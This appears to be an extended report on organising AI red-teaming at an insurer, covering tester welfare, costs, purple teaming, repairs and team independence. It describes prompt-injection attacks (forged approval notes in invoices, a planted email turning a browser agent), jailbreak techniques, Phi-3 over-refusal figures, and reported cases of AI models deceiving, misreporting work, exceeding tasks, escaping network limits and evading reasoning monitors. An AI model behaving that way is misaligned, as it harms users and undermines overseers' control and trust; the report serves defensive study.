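Some red-teamers spend their days getting a model to produce threats, racist abuse or encouragement to suicide, then reading and classifying the results. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this differs from content moderation because red-teamers play the abuser and help create the material, while moderators review what other people have made. The paper cites interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and in which those better at the work felt worse about themselves.

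Knowing that a victim isn't real may not fully protect red-teamers from distress. Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual learner, even though they knew she didn't exist. Volunteers who communicated with her only by text also showed stress, but less of it. But a short experiment can't show the effects of a year of testing. Pendse and colleagues reason mostly from other jobs and don't measure red-teamers, and participants in an early Anthropic exercise felt positive about their tasks. Nobody seems to know how common lasting harm is, but most of the precautions are cheap.

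Several ways to protect testers from distress come from acting. Actors who play disturbing characters use "de-roling", a routine that marks the end of the role, and then debrief about how it felt. A tester could attack the assistant from a separate computer profile, close that profile at the end of the session, and meet colleagues to discuss the experience as well as the results. Research on social workers suggests varying people's assignments, so one tester shouldn't spend months on self-harm cases. Content moderators make images smaller and turn off the sound.

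Gillespie and colleagues add content warnings, breaks and the right to opt out. Because employees may find it hard to refuse an assignment, a manager should offer the choice in private and have a substitute ready. For example, a claims handler who has just lost a parent should be able to decline to play a bereaved customer.

Counselling works only if people trust it. Some moderators avoided their employer's counsellors because they feared that what they said would get back to the company, so Pendse and colleagues recommend clearly separating counselling from the employer. In one study they cite, moderators who talked to colleagues had less distress, as did those with access to mental health services, but using the services made no significant difference. Counselling may still help, since the people in most distress may be the most likely to seek it. Low use also doesn't prove that few people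 need counselling, and Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who called a red-teaming event safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists.

Testers on short contracts often have no health benefits, so an insurer that hires people by the day should offer them the same support as its employees. It can also reduce their exposure to disturbing material by leaving general tests for violent or sexual content to the model's supplier. Its own testers will then mostly read about accidents, illness and death, which can still be upsetting but are already part of claims handlers' work.

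### When a team is cheaper than hired tests

Let F be the fixed yearly cost of an in-house team, including salaries, training and tools. Let c be the extra cost of each test it runs, such as computing and the doctor's fee, and let P be the price of the same test from an outside firm. For n tests a year, the team costs F + cn and the outside firm costs Pn. The team is cheaper when F + cn < Pn, or:

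n > F / (P − c)

The figures below are invented. If F is $600,000, P is $60,000 and c is $10,000, the two options cost the same at 12 tests a year.

| Tests a year | Outside firm | In-house team |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $240,000 | $640,000 |
| 12 | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| 20 | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |

The break-even point depends heavily on P, the price per test. If another firm charges $40,000, the break-even point rises to 20 tests. The insurer should therefore get several quotes for the same written scope. Average prices from a seller's survey are a poor substitute, because the seller has a financial interest in the result and the average may cover very different tests.

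A hired test also costs more than its invoice. Adversa AI's *Red teaming agentic AI* notes that the company's own staff still have to define the scope, coordinate the work, review the findings and arrange repairs. Adversa sells an automated testing platform, so it benefits when the alternatives look expensive, but the point is correct. The insurer should count only the costs that differ between the options, which excludes repairs because it has to make them whoever finds the flaws. If briefing and coordinating an outside firm takes an extra $15,000 of staff time per test, P is effectively $75,000 and the break-even point falls to just over 9 tests.

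A team may also be too small to run enough tests to break even. Three testers who each work 44 weeks a year provide 132 weeks of work. If a full test takes 12 weeks of work, they can run 11 tests a year, but they would need to run 12 to cover their cost.

Only the full tests that the insurer would otherwise buy count toward n. The insurer might change its assistant 20 times a year, but most changes need only an automated rerun of old tests, which costs very little. If the assistant needs four full tests a year, hired tests cost $400,000 less than the team. With five such products, the insurer would need 20 full tests a year, and the team would save it $400,000.

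A part-time group needs fewer tests to pay for itself because its fixed cost is much lower. Suppose the lead's time and the training cost $100,000 a year, and each test costs $20,000 because several people leave their regular jobs for a week. The group then pays for itself from the third test in a year, if its tests are as good as the firm's.

The formula may be wrong to treat any two tests as equal, since one might find the forged approval note while the other finds only rude poems. It also ignores confidentiality, which favours an in-house team when the tests involve the fraud manual or customers' medical files. An in-house team may also be faster, because an employee can start the day after a new model arrives, while an outside firm may be booked for weeks.

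In-house testers also remember last year's failures and know which clerk to ask about an odd payment. A hired firm may send new people who have to learn the system from scratch. But employees can leave too, and Adversa warns that AI security specialists are hard to recruit and even harder to keep. The insurer should have the team record its attacks as repeatable tests, so that others can run them after a tester leaves.

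The calculation compares two ways to pay for testing, but it doesn't measure whether the tests are worth buying at all. If a chatbot only tells customers the office hours, even one $60,000 test is probably a waste of money.

### A minimum programme for a small organisation

An insurance broker with 40 employees and one customer chatbot will never need 12 full tests a year. It can still test usefully with one person in charge of testing, a set of automated tests, an outside firm hired occasionally and a way for people to report failures.

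The responsible person needs time for the job, perhaps one day a week, and permission to switch the chatbot off. She keeps a record of what the chatbot can access and which model version it uses. CommBank's principles also call for a named employee accountable for each AI system, with the responsibilities in writing. If no one is named, the developer and the office manager may each assume that the other is reading the complaints.

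Her main tool is a regression suite, a set of tests she reruns after every change to check that old failures haven't returned. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), which ten banks helped write, recommends starting with the most worrying harms, writing an initial set of hostile prompts, then gradually expanding the set and making it harder. The broker might begin with 20 hostile messages, 10 documents with hidden instructions and 20 ordinary questions to check for excessive caution. Promptfoo's free edition could run all 50 many times a month.

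The handbook advises banks to test before launch and periodically afterwards, in an environment separate from the live system. The broker should do the same and run the suite every month, because the supplier may have made changes even if the broker hasn't. SecurityWeek's *Red Teaming AI*, a column by the security chief of a healthcare AI company, recommends logging details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random the responses are, to make failures easier to reproduce. The handbook also notes that people outside the development team often do the red teaming. In a small firm, a colleague from accounts could read the transcripts.

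Before a major change, the broker should buy a test from a specialist firm. A change is major if the chatbot gets a new model, a new kind of personal data or the power to do something new, such as cancel a policy. Adversa says that hired manual tests often suit organisations with few AI systems and infrequent releases. This is more credible than most of Adversa's advice, since it steers those customers away from the kind of platform Adversa sells. Adversa also warns that general security testers are likely to miss attacks specific to AI. The broker should therefore ask for examples of the firm's previous AI work, and also for the attacks in a form the broker can add to its own suite.

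Customers and employees will find some failures first. The broker can put a "report a problem" button in the chat and give staff an address for reports. The responsible person should read new reports every working day. For each confirmed failure, she records what happened, why, and what the broker changed, and adds a test for it. GDS also uses automated monitoring to flag possible problems in live conversations for a person to review. This helps when users don't notice that an answer is wrong.

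With this programme, nobody looks for new kinds of attack between the hired tests. The broker can partly make up for this by having a few colleagues spend an afternoon trying to break the chatbot before each release, much as GDS did with its first prototype. The broker should also keep the chatbot's permissions narrow, so that an unforeseen attack does less damage.

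## How should attackers and defenders work together?

A red team's findings protect the insurer only once the blue team acts on them. For the claims assistant, the blue team includes its developers, the staff who maintain the payment software and the security analysts who watch the logs. The red team can attack without telling these people, to see whether they notice, or it can attack with them present.

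### Testing in secret

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out detailed rules for covert tests of banks and other financial firms. Testers imitate real attackers on a firm's live systems, and the blue team has to prevent, detect and respond to the attack without knowing about it in advance. A separate control team knows about the test and manages its risks. The rules deal with cyberattacks in general, but the insurer could apply the same method to an AI product.

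For example, its red team could email doctored invoices to the live assistant from an invented policyholder's account, with any payments going to a bank account the insurer controls. The team already knows from its tests on the copy that the forged approval note sometimes works. The covert test would show how long the false payments go unnoticed, and whether the clerk who spots one knows whom to call.

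If defenders aren't told about a test, they may think the attack is real and shut down an important system or call the police. A real attack may also begin during the test, and the defenders then need to know which one to fight. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows the test to be revealed and finished cooperatively in such cases, but only as a last resort. One way to do this is "catch-and-release". When the defenders detect something, they ask the testers whether it is theirs, and if so they unblock the account or machine so that the test can go on. Otherwise, a block near the end could leave the firm not knowing whether the testers would have got the data out.

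### Testing together

In purple teaming, attackers and defenders share what they know during the attack. At the insurer, a tester might send the forged note while a developer looks at the text the model receives and an analyst looks for traces in the logs. If the developer adds a check, the tester can try to bypass it a few minutes later.

The ECB requires both a covert attack lasting at least twelve weeks and a joint purple-team exercise within ten weeks of the attack's end. Before the joint exercise starts, the defenders write their own account of the test, using at least a draft of the attackers' report, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025). The Dutch central bank, DNB (2026), also requires purple teaming in tests under its own framework, ART.

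In one form of the joint exercise, the teams repeat an attack step by step to find out why the defence failed. The attack may have left nothing in the logs, left a trace that nobody recognised as malicious, or set off an alert that somebody misjudged. Or the defenders may have responded properly and still failed to stop it. The false payment goes through each time, so these failures can look the same from the outside, but they need different repairs. The insurer might have to start logging the text it extracts from invoices, write a rule that flags approvals found only in a customer's email, or teach a clerk what the alert means.

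Purple teaming is the better choice for a new product, or for one with flaws that the insurer already knows about. If nobody monitors the assistant's payments, a covert test would take weeks to establish what the head of claims could have told the team at the start. A small firm like the broker may have no choice, since its one responsible person would already know about any test.

A covert test is better once the insurer has monitoring and wants to know whether it works. Defenders who expect an attack will probably look harder, so a joint exercise can't show how they perform on a normal day. The insurer could hold a purple exercise before launch and a covert test a few months later, then bring the teams back together to fix whatever the test exposed.

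The evidence for this advice comes mostly from experience. The ECB draws on numerous earlier tests but gives no figures for how much either exercise improved a firm's defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continuous purple teaming may raise the cost of attacks more than a single round of red teaming does. That is plausible, but they don't measure it, and repeating almost any kind of testing might work better than doing it once.

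### The break-fix cycle step by step

The teams can organise repairs as a break-fix cycle, whether or not they attack together. For the claims assistant, one round might go like this:

1. The red team attacks a fixed version and records every attempt and success.
2. Both teams work out why the successful attacks succeeded.
3. The person responsible for the repair chooses one, and the developers build it in the test copy.
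4. The developers rerun the known attacks, along with ordinary claims, to check that the repair works and hasn't broken anything.
5. The red team attacks the repaired version with old and new attacks.
6. If too many succeed, another round begins. Otherwise the insurer releases the repair and keeps the attacks as permanent tests.

The insurer has to decide what "too many" means before the first round. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow from computer security the principle that an attack should cost more than the attacker can gain. If 4% of doctored invoices succeed and each success pays €200, a fraudster earns an average of €8 per invoice. A repair that cuts the success rate to 0.5% reduces this to €1. If the insurer also lowers the limit for automatic payments to €50, the average falls to €0.25. That may still be worthwhile for someone who can generate invoices with software, so the insurer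 might also limit how many claims one customer can submit.

#### Microsoft's Phi-3 models

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft used the cycle to make its small Phi-3 language models safer. In each round, one team assembled training examples, trained the models on them and ran benchmarks to choose a candidate. A separate red team then attacked the candidate, and its findings guided the next set of examples.

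The red team played two kinds of attacker. A low-skilled one simply asked for harmful content, either in one message or over a conversation that GPT-4 conducted. An intermediate one used encodings and well-known jailbreaks, or began with harmless questions and gradually moved to harmful ones. The testers checked the automated scores by hand and corrected any errors.

After several rounds (Microsoft doesn't say how many), the models produced 75% less harmful content on average across the harm categories. Microsoft measured this on prompts its own red team had used. Since that team's findings had shaped the training, the models may have improved less against attacks the team hadn't thought of. Microsoft's testers later found such a gap in a related model, Phi-3.5-MoE. It resisted common jailbreaks, but role-play over several turns got it to produce violent content, fake news and hate speech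 in all four languages tested.

The models also refused many legitimate requests. Microsoft ran XSTest, a public benchmark of 250 safe prompts, some of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |
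| Phi-2 (Microsoft's earlier model) | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Microsoft presents Phi-3's refusals of safe prompts as the usual trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many safe ones. Microsoft gives no XSTest results for Phi-3 before the safety training, so readers can't tell how many of the wrongful refusals that training caused.

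#### OpenAI's Atlas browser

OpenAI's December 2025 update to its Atlas browser is an example from a product already in use. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker that writes a prompt injection and tries it in a simulator. The simulator returns the browser agent's actions and its reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and the attacker uses them to improve its next attempt. In one attack, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

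When OpenAI retrained the agent, it concentrated on attacks that the current version failed to resist. It also studied the records of successful attacks for ways to improve the monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards. When it sees outsiders using a new technique, it can put that technique through the same process.

OpenAI didn't publish attack success rates from before or after the update, or say how long the fix took. The case therefore shows that a company can find an attack itself and release a fix, but not how much safer the fix made the browser.

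OpenAI has since put more emphasis on limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) includes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like an ordinary email about a company restructuring, and it worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI says that filters usually miss attacks this well developed. It has therefore added a check, Safe Url, that looks for information from the conversation being sent to a third party. The system then either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it, which can help even when the model has been fooled. The check also covers the pages that Atlas opens.

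In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its latest model, GPT-5.6, scored above 97% on several of its own tests for prompt injections in browsing and developer tools. That model had months of further training, so its scores can't show what the December update achieved. OpenAI doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that outside experts call the risks "a feature not a bug", and Anthropic calls the problem "far from" solved. A company that deploys such an agent should budget for repairs for as long as the agent runs.

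### Who owns the repair

At Microsoft, the red team reports flaws and the product teams repair them. This division makes sense because the developers know the code and will have to maintain the repair, while the testers can move on to the next product. It also means the testers aren't checking their own repairs when they retest.

The arrangement fails if nobody has to act on a finding. Suppose the red team reports the forged approval note. The assistant's developers think the payment software should verify approvals, and the payment team thinks the assistant should stop accepting forged notes, so each team closes its copy of the report. The insurer has paid for the test and still has the flaw, and more of its employees know how to exploit it. Nobody schedules a retest, because there is no repair to test. After this happens a few times, testers may stop pursuing findings that involve more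 than one department, which are often the serious ones.

*Organization Matters* draws on earlier research to recommend that organisations decide how to follow up on red teaming, including reporting, disclosure and mitigation. At the insurer, each finding should have one named owner, a deadline, and a manager who must approve any request from the owner to accept the risk. Microsoft notes that one weakness may need several fixes, so one person should be responsible for the whole finding, even if others do some of the work. If the proper fix will take two months, the owner should also be able to order a temporary one on the first day, such as sending all repair invoices to a clerk.

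### Keeping some attacks back

Developers who see 30 doctored invoices may build a fix that stops those 30 and little else, leaving the flaw in place. For example, they could add a filter for the phrase "approved by claims manager", or train the model on the invoices until it recognises their style. As OpenAI notes, research on adaptive attackers has found that models trained on a limited set of attacks can remain vulnerable to people who change their methods.

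When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, it reran the stored attacks that people had written for a prompt-injection contest. The model resisted all of them; the one recorded success turned out to be a grading error. OpenAI then had GPT-Red, its automated attacker, develop new attacks on the model in the same setting, and just under 4% of those attempts succeeded. If OpenAI had only rerun the old attacks, it would have missed these failures. Google DeepMind also tests defences with fixed attacks and then adaptive ones in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

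A red team can detect overfitting by withholding some of its attacks from the developers. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all the datasets from another area, in which agents work on software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these withheld sets. OpenAI had chosen some of its strongest attacks for testing, so the lower scores don't mean that half of ordinary attacks succeed. The results show that the training helped against attacks it hadn't included, though OpenAI built both the attacks and the tests.

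The insurer can do this on a small scale. Suppose its red team has 60 doctored invoices that work. It gives the developers 30, all with the instruction in typed text, and keeps back 22 more typed invoices and 8 photographs. After the repair, none of the 30 shared invoices works, but 2 of the 22 typed invoices kept back and all 8 photographs still do. The repair is fairly good for typed text and useless for photographs, but testing only the shared invoices would not have revealed these failures.

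The red team may withhold a whole type of attack only before launch. If customers can already use the assistant, the red team should tell the developers about the photographs at once and hold back only some of the examples, because otherwise it would be leaving a known vulnerability unfixed for the sake of its experiment.

Purple teaming makes overfitting more likely because the developers watch the attacks as they happen. One tester should therefore prepare the withheld set of invoices before the joint session and keep it out of the room. The team can use the set properly only once, because after the developers have studied the failures, those invoices are known attacks and the testers have to write new ones.

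The team also needs new attacks when the insurer changes models. OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine models and found that an attack tailored to one didn't always work on the others. If the old invoices fail against a new model, the model may be more robust, or the invoices may just be better tailored to the old model.

### Measuring whether cooperation works

Microsoft's Phi-3 report and OpenAI's Atlas posts don't report how long it took to detect an attack or repair a flaw. The insurer can record both times itself, along with how many repairs keep working and how many honest customers the repairs inconvenience.

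| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first successful attack until a defender recognises it | Leaving out attacks that nobody detected |
| Time to repair | From the confirmed finding until the repair reaches the live product | Stopping the clock when somebody closes the report |
| Repairs that survive | Share that still work when the red team retests with withheld attacks | Retesting only with attacks the developers have seen |
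| New refusals | Honest requests accepted before the repair and refused after it | Comparing only the totals |

Average detection time can make a bad result look good because it leaves out undetected attacks. Suppose a covert test produces ten false payments, and the defenders notice four of them, after 1, 2, 4 and 9 days. The average detection time is four days, even though the defenders missed six payments. The report should include both the number caught, four of ten, and the detection times for those four.

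The time taken to fix each flaw should be reported with its severity, because a team can improve its average by fixing trivial flaws first. The insurer should record temporary measures separately from permanent fixes. If it starts sending all repair invoices to a clerk within a day and installs the permanent fix after two months, customers' money is at risk for a day, but the clerks have two months of extra work.

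The survival rate will often be based on few cases. If 9 of 12 repairs survive, the rate is 75%, and one more failure would lower it to 67%. The insurer will learn more from the three failed repairs than from the rate. If all three were changes to the system prompt, it should probably make the next repair in the payment software.

To check for new refusals, the team can run the same 500 honest claims before and after a repair. OpenAI ran its own tests for excessive refusals on GPT-5.6 and says it found no problem. Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly refuses 10 of the 500 claims before the repair and 25 after it. The total rises by 15, but a claim-by-claim comparison might show 18 new refusals and 3 claims that the assistant now accepts. Someone should read those 18 and run them again in case the model's answers vary. If most come from garages that print a manager's approval on their genuine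 invoices, the repair is making the assistant refuse honest customers as well as forgers.

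## Can a red team be independent of the organisation that employs it?

The insurer's managers can stop its red team from warning that a repair is rejecting honest customers, because they pay the team's salaries, approve its budget and can dismiss its members. Under the ISO/IEC definition, which requires freedom from another's control or authority, no in-house red team is independent. But an employer can give up some of its control. For example, the insurer might let the team choose its own targets while the head of claims still decides when the assistant goes live.

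### What to check

A company can call its red team independent without changing how the team works. The answers to six questions are more informative than that label, and most of them can be found in the company's own records.

| Question | Where to look | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the targets? | The tests the team proposed last year and the tests it ran | Managers keep rejecting tests of the payment connection |
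| Who sets the deadline? | The dates of the test and the launch | The test ends the day before the launch |
| Whom does the team report to? | Who appraises the lead and approves her budget | The same manager's bonus depends on the launch |
| Who can overrule a finding? | Differences between the draft and final reports | Severity ratings fall without a written reason |
| Who may delay a release? | What happened after earlier serious findings | Every product launched on time regardless |
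| Who sees the report? | The list of recipients | Only the product's developers receive it |

One sign of independence isn't enough. The right to delay a release is of little use if testing starts after the launch. A red team's record can also be ambiguous. If the team has never delayed a release, the products may have been in good shape, or the team may have learned not to ask for delays.

Managers need the power to overrule findings, because testers and automated graders make mistakes and some flaws cost less than their repair. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation doesn't have to address every risk its red team identifies. But managers should keep a record of what they overrule. If the head of claims decides to accept a risk until March, for example, he should write that under the finding rather than delete it, so that the board knows about the risk and can disagree with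 him.

People outside the company may need to see some findings too. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, criticises OpenAI for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

### Seventeen interviews in China

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who worked in or close to red teaming in China. Eight tested AI in-house, including three engineers who did it alongside their main jobs. The others were a product manager responsible for red teaming, two testers at outsourcing firms, five university researchers and an outside expert on a government project. The first two interviews were pilots, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. Ren, Cheon and Li labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

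Much of the trouble came from testing too late. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before public release. By then the company has spent most of the development money, so a serious finding requires expensive rework and might delay the launch.

One tester's team broke into a weather prediction product through a backdoor, paused the sensors linked to the AI system and generated false reports of weather disasters. The testers had made the reports entertaining, and at first the leaders were pleased and thought the material could promote the product on social media. When it became clear that the flaw lay in the system's architecture and that the defenders, or blue team, could not repair it, the leaders angrily ordered the testers to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. Another tester recalled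 that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later.

Both of these testers worked for outsourcing firms, so hiring outsiders doesn't remove the pressure. A client who pays for a test may also want a clean result, and the firm wants the client's next contract.

#### Junior testers and senior engineers

In one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. In another case, the red team consisted of four part-time interns. A red team can reasonably be smaller than the blue team, because defenders have to maintain the whole system while an attacker needs only one way in. The difference in rank is more worrying, because a junior tester may hesitate to call a senior engineer's design dangerous if that engineer could later influence her promotion.

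The tester who described the six juniors also used software to make up for the team's small size. His team needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to attack a model, and good examples were scarce, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many versions. The team eventually began to lead the exercises. Software can do the work of extra testers this way, but it can't give junior testers more authority.

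Managers can restrict a red team through its budget. An engineer at an e-commerce company told researchers that leading firms such as Microsoft and Baidu could afford to take security seriously, while companies trying to catch up cared mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users.

#### Lists from regulators

An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor online content. His team wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would reproduce them. At a social media company, four colleagues divided up a similar list to check an AI system that comments on users' posts, and they discussed only the words they had been assigned.

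When somebody outside the company effectively picks the targets, the red team doesn't become more independent, because it may have no time or permission to look for anything else. The e-commerce engineer explained the attitude behind such testing by saying that regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it would "aim to be the second least" compliant. If the insurer tested only for phrases on a regulator's list, it would never find the forged approval note.

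Outside requirements can still strengthen a red team, because the company's managers can't waive them. One participant tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually, and its early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards. She joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides, but the director could not have persuaded her to lower Apple's standards.

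#### When testers know the system too well

A university researcher warned that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws in that training, which makes them less creative and leads them to attack where the defenders are ready. The expert on the government project, by contrast, said his manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid any attack already documented online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed it. But the engineers may not have fixed it, and trying an old attack takes little effort.

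Some in-house testers also recommended repairs for the flaws they found, so at a retest they would be judging their own advice.

#### How far the interviews can be trusted

Seventeen interviews can't show how common these problems are. Ren, Cheon and Li recruited people through social networks and asked them to suggest others, which tends to bring in people with similar experiences. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. The study relies on participants' own accounts, and a manager might have remembered the same events differently. The hint about letting the blue team win, the six juniors and the ChatGPT method all came from one person, and the weather story came from another.

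The use of keyword lists may also be largely due to Chinese regulation. Late testing and pressure from managers seem more likely to occur elsewhere too, since companies in any country have launch dates. The interviews are therefore a useful list of things that can go wrong, but the insurer can't use them to estimate how likely each one is.

### Should the team ask whether to build the system?

The testers in these interviews mostly received a finished product and looked for ways to make it fail. Majumdar and colleagues argue that this misses the original purpose of red teaming, which was to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. They want red teams involved in seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement.

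When a project starts, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who wants the project and why, and which new problems it might create. It would imagine how the product could work as designed and still fail commercially, ethically or socially. It would make the project's backers write down what the system must never do. During design, it would examine how people might come to rely too much on the product and whether the plans include adequate monitoring.

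In the insurer's case, the red team could have asked why the assistant needs to pay claims by itself. If the aim is to pay customers faster, the assistant could prepare each file for a clerk to approve with one click. A forged note would then have to fool the clerk as well as the model. Discussing this before the payment connection is built takes an afternoon, but redesigning the product afterwards could take months. The weather testers might have been better received if they had questioned the architecture at the design stage.

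Organised dissent has precedents in intelligence work. After its failures in the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to challenge prevailing assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues note that the film *World War Z* turned this into a partly fictional rule that a "10th man" must disagree if everyone else agrees. The CIA created its Red Cell unit after the attacks of September 11, 2001. These examples show that governments saw a need for organised dissent, but not that the units improved their decisions.

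There are good reasons to be cautious about giving a red team this role. Someone who is good at hiding instructions in invoices may know little about whether an insurer should automate claims. Majumdar and colleagues would answer that the team should include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the business. But to question the whole project, a broader team would still have to challenge the executives who approved it, and they have more power over the team than developers annoyed by a bug report. If the team also helps shape the design, it may later be reluctant to find that design unsafe.

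The insurer could therefore give the red team the right to ask questions and receive written answers, but leave the decision to the managers responsible for the result. Different people should attack the finished product, because they will be less attached to the design and less likely to assume that the early discussion dealt with its weaknesses.

### What insiders can do

An in-house team has advantages that a more independent team would struggle to match. The insurer's tester thought of forging an approval note because she had read real claim files. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Few outsiders could get that many records of real work.

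Insiders can also respond quickly to an alert, which a firm that visits once a year can't do. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

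#### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

Internal findings can also stop a release. OpenAI planned to launch a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it had shelved it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

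The model had also become less likely to stop before completing a task, a problem OpenAI calls "model laziness". In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain describes how difficult it is to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Someone who cared mainly about sales might have accepted this trade-off. Shelving the model also had a commercial cost, since the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and, as Jackson notes, some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

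The case is weaker evidence for the independence of red teams. The press reports mention internal tests but don't say that a red team ran them. They quote Jain's reasons but don't identify who made the decision or say whether anyone at OpenAI argued for a release. After months of security incidents, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already joined calls for slower AI development, so he and the safety staff may have wanted the same thing. Independence matters most when testers and their boss disagree, as the weather testers discovered.

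Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it. He argues that every supplier gains from having the best model on the market, and that a competitor may release a risky model while a careful company waits. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. An honest internal red team wouldn't fully answer his objection, because its employer could still ignore its findings.

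#### What happened next

OpenAI kept working on the underlying model. On October 26 it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

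In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by thezvi, OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The omissions resemble one of the faults for which GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, but because OpenAI's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6.1 Astra.

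OpenAI may have fixed enough to meet the same standard, or it may have accepted a lower one. Outsiders can't tell which without the results for GPT-6.1 Astra and the standard it missed. The insurer can avoid this uncertainty by writing its release criteria before testing starts and sending them to the board. If the head of claims later wants to relax them, he will have to do it openly.

### Four safeguards against pressure

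The insurer could give the red team a separate reporting line, require managers to sign for the risks they accept, rotate testers, and have outsiders review the team's work. Ren, Cheon and Li did not test these safeguards, so the ratings below are inferences from the problems their participants described.

| Safeguard | Testing left until the end | Pressure to go easy | Targets limited to a list | Too much familiarity |
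|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | Some help | Much help | Some help | No help |
| Signed acceptance of risk | Some help | Much help, if the finding reaches the report | No help | No help |
| Staff rotation | No help | Some help | Some help | Much help |
| Periodic outside review | Some help | Some help | Much help | Much help |

#### A separate reporting line

The red team's lead should report to someone who gains nothing from the launch, such as the chief risk officer, who should also approve her budget and write her appraisal. The head of claims, for example, could still hint that she should go easy on a claims assistant, but he couldn't punish her for refusing. Junior testers need the same protection from the engineers whose work they attack. Bank supervisors use a related idea called "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with enough skill and standing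 to change a decision.

A new reporting line doesn't give the team earlier access to a product, though. The insurer would also need a rule that no AI project gets development money until the red team has put its questions in writing. The chief risk officer and the head of claims probably both report to the same chief executive, so the new reporting line may not protect the team if she badly wants the launch. In that case, the red team's lead needs a way to reach the board.

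#### Signed acceptance of risk

A manager who wants to launch with a known flaw should sign a short statement of the flaw, its likely cost and the date the acceptance expires. Suppose the insurer expects 500 doctored invoices a month, of which 4% succeed at a cost of €200 each. The head of claims would be accepting a loss of about €4,000 a month. If the loss comes out of his own budget, he has a reason to consider it carefully before signing.

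Requiring a manager to sign for each accepted risk works only for findings that somebody writes down. If a manager merely hints that the team should stop testing something, there is no document to sign, and the team may stop looking. An order to stop or narrow a test should therefore need a signature too. The testing software can also send its log to the chief risk officer every night, so that a sudden drop in attacks is visible. Signing can become a formality for a manager who has to do it forty times a year, but if each signature has an expiry date, he at least has to look at each risk again.

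#### Staff rotation

New testers don't yet share the team's assumptions, but replacing everyone at once would lose the team's knowledge of the systems. In a part-time group, the insurer could keep the same lead and replace one or two borrowed members for each test. The newcomers should attack the assistant for a day before they read any old reports, which might lead them to just repeat what their predecessors tried.

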